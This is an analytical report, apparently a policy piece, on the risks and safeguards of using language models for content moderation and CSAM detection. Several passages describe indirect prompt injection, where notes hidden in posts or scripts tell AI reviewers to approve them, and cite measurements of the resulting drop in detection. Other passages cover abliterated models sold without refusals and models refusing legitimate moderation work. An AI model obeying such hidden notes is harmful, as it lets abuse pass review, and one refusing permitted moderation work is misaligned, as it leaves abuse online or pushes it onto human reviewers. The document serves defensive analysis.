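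Sexual content about children belongs in the last group, and people have tried to get it this way. LLMBase's *OpenAI child safety policies block AI-generated CSAM*, a summary of the company's account, reports that some users have asked OpenAI's models to describe abusive images and that some have uploaded such images during fictional sexual roleplay. OpenAI uses context-aware classifiers and expert reviewers to catch these attempts.

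The most direct safeguard is to let the system return only labels. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation tool that returns yes-or-no flags and a score for each category. The classifier described in Hive's *CSAM detection API reference* returns three probabilities, for CSAM, pornography and anything else. Someone who stole access to either could misuse it to classify content but could not make it write propaganda. If a company builds a label-only service from a general model, its own server has to enforce the limit, because a person with direct access to the model could ask for text.

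If the model returns only a label, a detective can't learn from it what a message in Amharic means. For translation, a customer might loosen Azure's filter for prompts and keep it strict for answers, but a faithful translation of a threat would probably trigger the answer filter.

Developers could also make open models less dangerous by removing harmful topics from their training data. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, though it calls the technical safeguards for open models immature overall. However, more filtering could make models worse at moderation. De Kock and colleagues suspected that models already misread extremist slang because developers had filtered toxic language out of the training data.

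### Practising on a classifier

An offender with unrestricted access to a classifier and its results might learn which files pass before uploading them elsewhere. This risk is inferred from how classifiers work, and the public accounts of OpenAI's CSAM classifier describe no such case.

The main safeguard is to control who can submit files. OpenAI requires customers to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which ROOST says is normal for free tools that detect new CSAM. An offender would have to pass as an organisation that does this work, and a customer that submitted a lot of abusive material without reporting any would look suspicious. A provider could also cap the number of submissions or return a broad category instead of an exact score. But legitimate customers need the exact score to set their own thresholds and decide which images reviewers should see first.

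Nobody can impose these limits on a moderation model that people run on their own computers. This is a reason to keep CSAM classifiers behind an approval process even if hate speech models are free to download. Releasing a hate speech model carries less risk because an offender who practises on it learns to phrase insults politely, which many offenders can already do.

Publishing error rates in model cards raises a similar worry, because offenders can read them. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers should disclose weaknesses anyway, since "Hiding them doesn't make them go away." Their argument seems stronger, because a service can use an average detection rate to plan how much human review it needs, while an offender can learn very little from it about whether a particular image will pass.

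### Instructions hidden in the content

The person who writes a post also writes part of the moderation model's prompt. In the sample prompt from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, that part includes the username and profile as well as the post. If any of this text includes an instruction to approve the post, the model may follow it instead of the policy. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

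By default, Azure checks for direct attempts by the user to override a model's instructions. Its separate check for instructions hidden in other content is off unless the customer turns it on. A moderation team that leaves it off, perhaps because it would reject posts the team needs to classify, depends on the model to ignore any instructions hidden in a post.

People already hide instructions in material under review. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, has reported the first case it has observed of hidden instructions aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Search Engine Journal lists several other cases, including academic preprints found in July 2025 with hidden requests for a good review. It also cites a study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden instructions. In the summer of 2026, an American court filing was found to contain hidden instructions,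 and the court sanctioned the plaintiff. In the sports club's case, someone could hide a similar note in one of the club's documents to persuade the former pupils' software that the document was irrelevant.

It is unclear how common hidden instructions are in users' posts. Google surveyed them on the web and found that some were harmless pranks. The survey drew on 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs and comment sections, but left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

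The best measurement of the effect comes from a test on computer code. Cloudflare runs other companies' programs on its network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026, its staff found scripts containing notes to AI reviewers claiming that the code was safe. For Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), researchers then added similar notes to 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and gave the scripts to seven models.

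With a moderate number of notes, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Another fell from 72% to 67%, one stayed the same, and the other four caught more of the scripts than before, apparently because the notes looked suspicious. In some tests, two of the most capable models returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. If a network leaves unclassified posts up, a note that causes either result helps the author as much as one that produces a false "safe".

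These rates may not carry over to social media moderation, because a post is much shorter than a program and a hateful caption contains no working code to check. The researchers also used a script to write the notes, and notes written by real people may be subtler.

Cloudflare recommends deleting programmers' comments before the model reads the code, and checking any claim of safety against what the code does. A social network can't delete the words of a post, because it has to judge them. It can leave out the profile and username when the decision doesn't need them, though the model then loses context that may show whether the poster is a bigot or a charity. It can also have a person review every post that contains a note to AI reviewers, but it would have to pay for that work, and some of the posts will be jokes or articles about prompt injection.

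### Missing records

Microsoft uncovered the Storm-2139 thefts because it noticed what somebody was generating with its customers' keys. Modified abuse monitoring removes human review of prompts, so a theft from an approved customer might go unnoticed for longer.

Companies that release open-weight models don't know how people use them, as NPR noted in a May 2026 report carried by the radio station WYSU. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that nobody can monitor misuse of these models, but credits open models with spreading power more widely and making safety research possible.

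The lack of records has therefore been observed, but the case that it causes harm rests mostly on argument. Such harm would be hard to document because an organisation without logs has little to show an investigator.

The organisation can keep its own log, but a full record of prompts and answers duplicates the worst material it handles. A law firm's log would contain confidential evidence, and a hotline's could contain CSAM, which the hotline may have no right to keep in an ordinary database. A lighter log could record who sent each request, when, for which task and about which file, without copying the file itself. Reviewers could use it to spot an API key that suddenly sends ten times its usual traffic, or an employee who opens cases assigned to somebody else, but not an authorised employee who asks for new abusive text while working on the right case.

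### Scores treated as proof

A high CSAM score is a reason for a person to review the image. If a service reports or bans people on the score alone, some of them will be innocent. In fal's test of OpenAI's classifier, which Newsroom America reported, reviewers did not confirm 28% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Some of those images may have been known CSAM or have broken another rule, but a service that reported automatically would have treated all the flags alike.

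In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had mistakenly flagged photographs a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's groin to show a doctor an infection. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the man's account. Google's human reviewers had also looked at the photographs, but they did not catch the mistake because they could not tell why he had taken them.

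Having people confirm flags still removes many errors, and small services can manage it. Runway, which makes AI video tools, reviews all flagged content by hand and sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. But at the invented rates used earlier for a CSAM classifier, a large service that receives a billion images would have to review more than a million flags, most of them on harmless pictures.

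Some of the harm falls on reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that seeing large amounts of traumatic material can harm investigators' mental health, and they list protecting investigators among the reasons to use classifiers. ROOST adds that a responsible service needs trained reviewers, a record of each decision and a reliable way to report. Its free program, Coop, also handles appeals, but the service still has to find the reviewers.

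### The market for unrestricted models

Some companies sell access to models that do not refuse, which lets teams avoid these negotiations. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, runs abliteration.ai and names trust and safety teams among its intended customers. Its latest model, released in September 2026, is a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

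Abliteration mostly offers to write text for trust and safety teams. Its page *AI for trust and safety teams training toxic content classifiers* explains that a team needs toxic examples, paired with harmless ones, to train a classifier, and that ordinary providers often block requests for toxic text. The need is real, because the Qwen3Guard team and Karne both had trouble getting models to write harmful examples.

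By the company's own account, customers get these controls:

- a "policy gateway" that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, according to rules the customer writes;
- separate keys and quotas for each project;
- a reason code for every decision, which the customer can send to its own monitoring system;
- policies with version histories, which a team can try out before enforcing them.

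The last item comes from *Platform overview*. Most of the others come from the company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, which has the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." These are the vendor's descriptions of its own product, without test results.

If the controls work as described, they could protect a social network from careless employees. They do much less to protect the public from a malicious customer, because that customer can write a permissive policy or no policy at all. In *Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*, Abliteration tells customers to apply their own review and access controls where their work requires them.

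The company does set some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*) that its models won't write text describing CSAM or self-harm and can't make images or video. These limits are sensible, but because of them the service may not help a child-protection unit or Müller's psychiatric transcription company.

Two other policies make misuse harder to trace. By default, Abliteration keeps no prompts or answers, only data such as times, token counts and error codes. This suits customers with confidential material, but Fame Systems notes that investigators may lack the information to establish what happened. The company also requires no standard identity check, because it considers such checks a poor way to separate legitimate use from abuse. That is partly right, since a criminal can have a valid passport, but a check would make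 it easier to find someone who had misused the service and to keep out banned customers.

In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder, Devon, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares uncensored models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Some security firms find the models useful for simulating attacks, while others prefer to train existing models further for their own purposes.

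Abliteration is not the only seller. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers modified versions of GLM and DeepSeek from several providers through one connection, and switches automatically if a provider fails. Banning one seller would therefore achieve little. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, proposes remedies that include obligations for companies that host models for others. Such rules could apply to the sellers, but not to a person who downloads a model and runs it at home.

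A team that only needs labels has little reason to buy an unrestricted model. Uncensored models labelled hate speech slightly less accurately than safety-trained ones in the direct comparison described earlier. Abliteration's listed price is also about $5 per million tokens, 500 times that of CoPE-B-S1.

### The harm from keeping safeguards tight

Refusing these requests also causes harm. As in the earlier example, a platform whose model won't classify the worst posts either leaves more abuse online or passes it to its reviewers. Researchers have measured such refusals, and both effects follow directly from them, but no platform has published the size of either effect.

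Strict conditions can also leave small services with no tool. ROOST warns that if governments tighten the rules without improving the tools, only established companies may be able to comply.

The claim that refusals drive professionals to less supervised tools has weaker support. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained about refusals of harmless requests after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Abliteration's advertising targets such people. But the advertising shows only whom the company hopes to attract, and the complaints concerned cybersecurity and biology. Abliteration lists testing AI agents for banks and other large firms among its first areas of strong demand. No one has published a count of moderation teams, hotlines or law firms that switched because a model refused.

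The claim is still plausible, and if it's true, a strict provider can make misuse harder to detect. A historian who moves from Azure to a model on a laptop is no longer subject to Microsoft's monitoring or its filter. This matters little for one historian, but a police unit that did the same would process its evidence on a system nobody outside the unit could check.

Looser safeguards seem better on balance for labelling hate speech, because a label is nearly useless to a bigot. The case for them is weaker when a tool describes child abuse or writes realistic threats, because one stolen access key could lead to serious harm.

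### Designs that reduce both harms

| Design | Misuse it limits | How it helps legitimate users | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only output | Writing new abuse | Prevents most written refusals | No translations or summaries |
| Separate credentials | Theft of one key opening every service | Lets a company loosen one task and leave the rest alone | Upkeep; quotas that run out in a crisis |
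| Purpose limits | Use of approved access for other tasks | Gives a provider a narrower request to approve | Delay when a new task is urgent |
| Audit | Misuse that continues unnoticed | Can also reveal items that got no answer | Sensitive records, and people to read them |
| Human confirmation | Wrongful bans and reports; verdicts changed by hidden notes | Corrects mistakes before they affect users | Exposure to abuse; slower decisions |

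Label-only output gives the most protection for the least inconvenience when the job requires only a label. It doesn't prevent wrong labels, so a service that reports people to the police still needs human confirmation. Auditing prevents nothing by itself, but it lets an organisation discover that another safeguard has failed.

The social network could combine a label-only model with a general one. It could send every post to the label-only model under a key that can't request free text, and let a few specialists use the general model, under a second key, to translate and summarise the posts that need it. The network would log each specialist request by post number, and a colleague outside the team could reopen a random sample every month. Since most posts would never reach the general model, the network would audit far fewer prompts and lose much less if someone stole the second key.

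A police unit can't rely on labels to the same extent, because it needs timelines and translations. It could instead give the model access to one case at a time, and only while that case is open. Each officer would have a separate login, and an officer would check the original messages before anyone acted on the model's summary. Limiting access to one case would slow searches for the same offender across cases, which are one of the things investigators most want from these tools. The unit could allow such searches with a supervisor's approval, but in an emergency it would need a supervisor who can answer within minutes.
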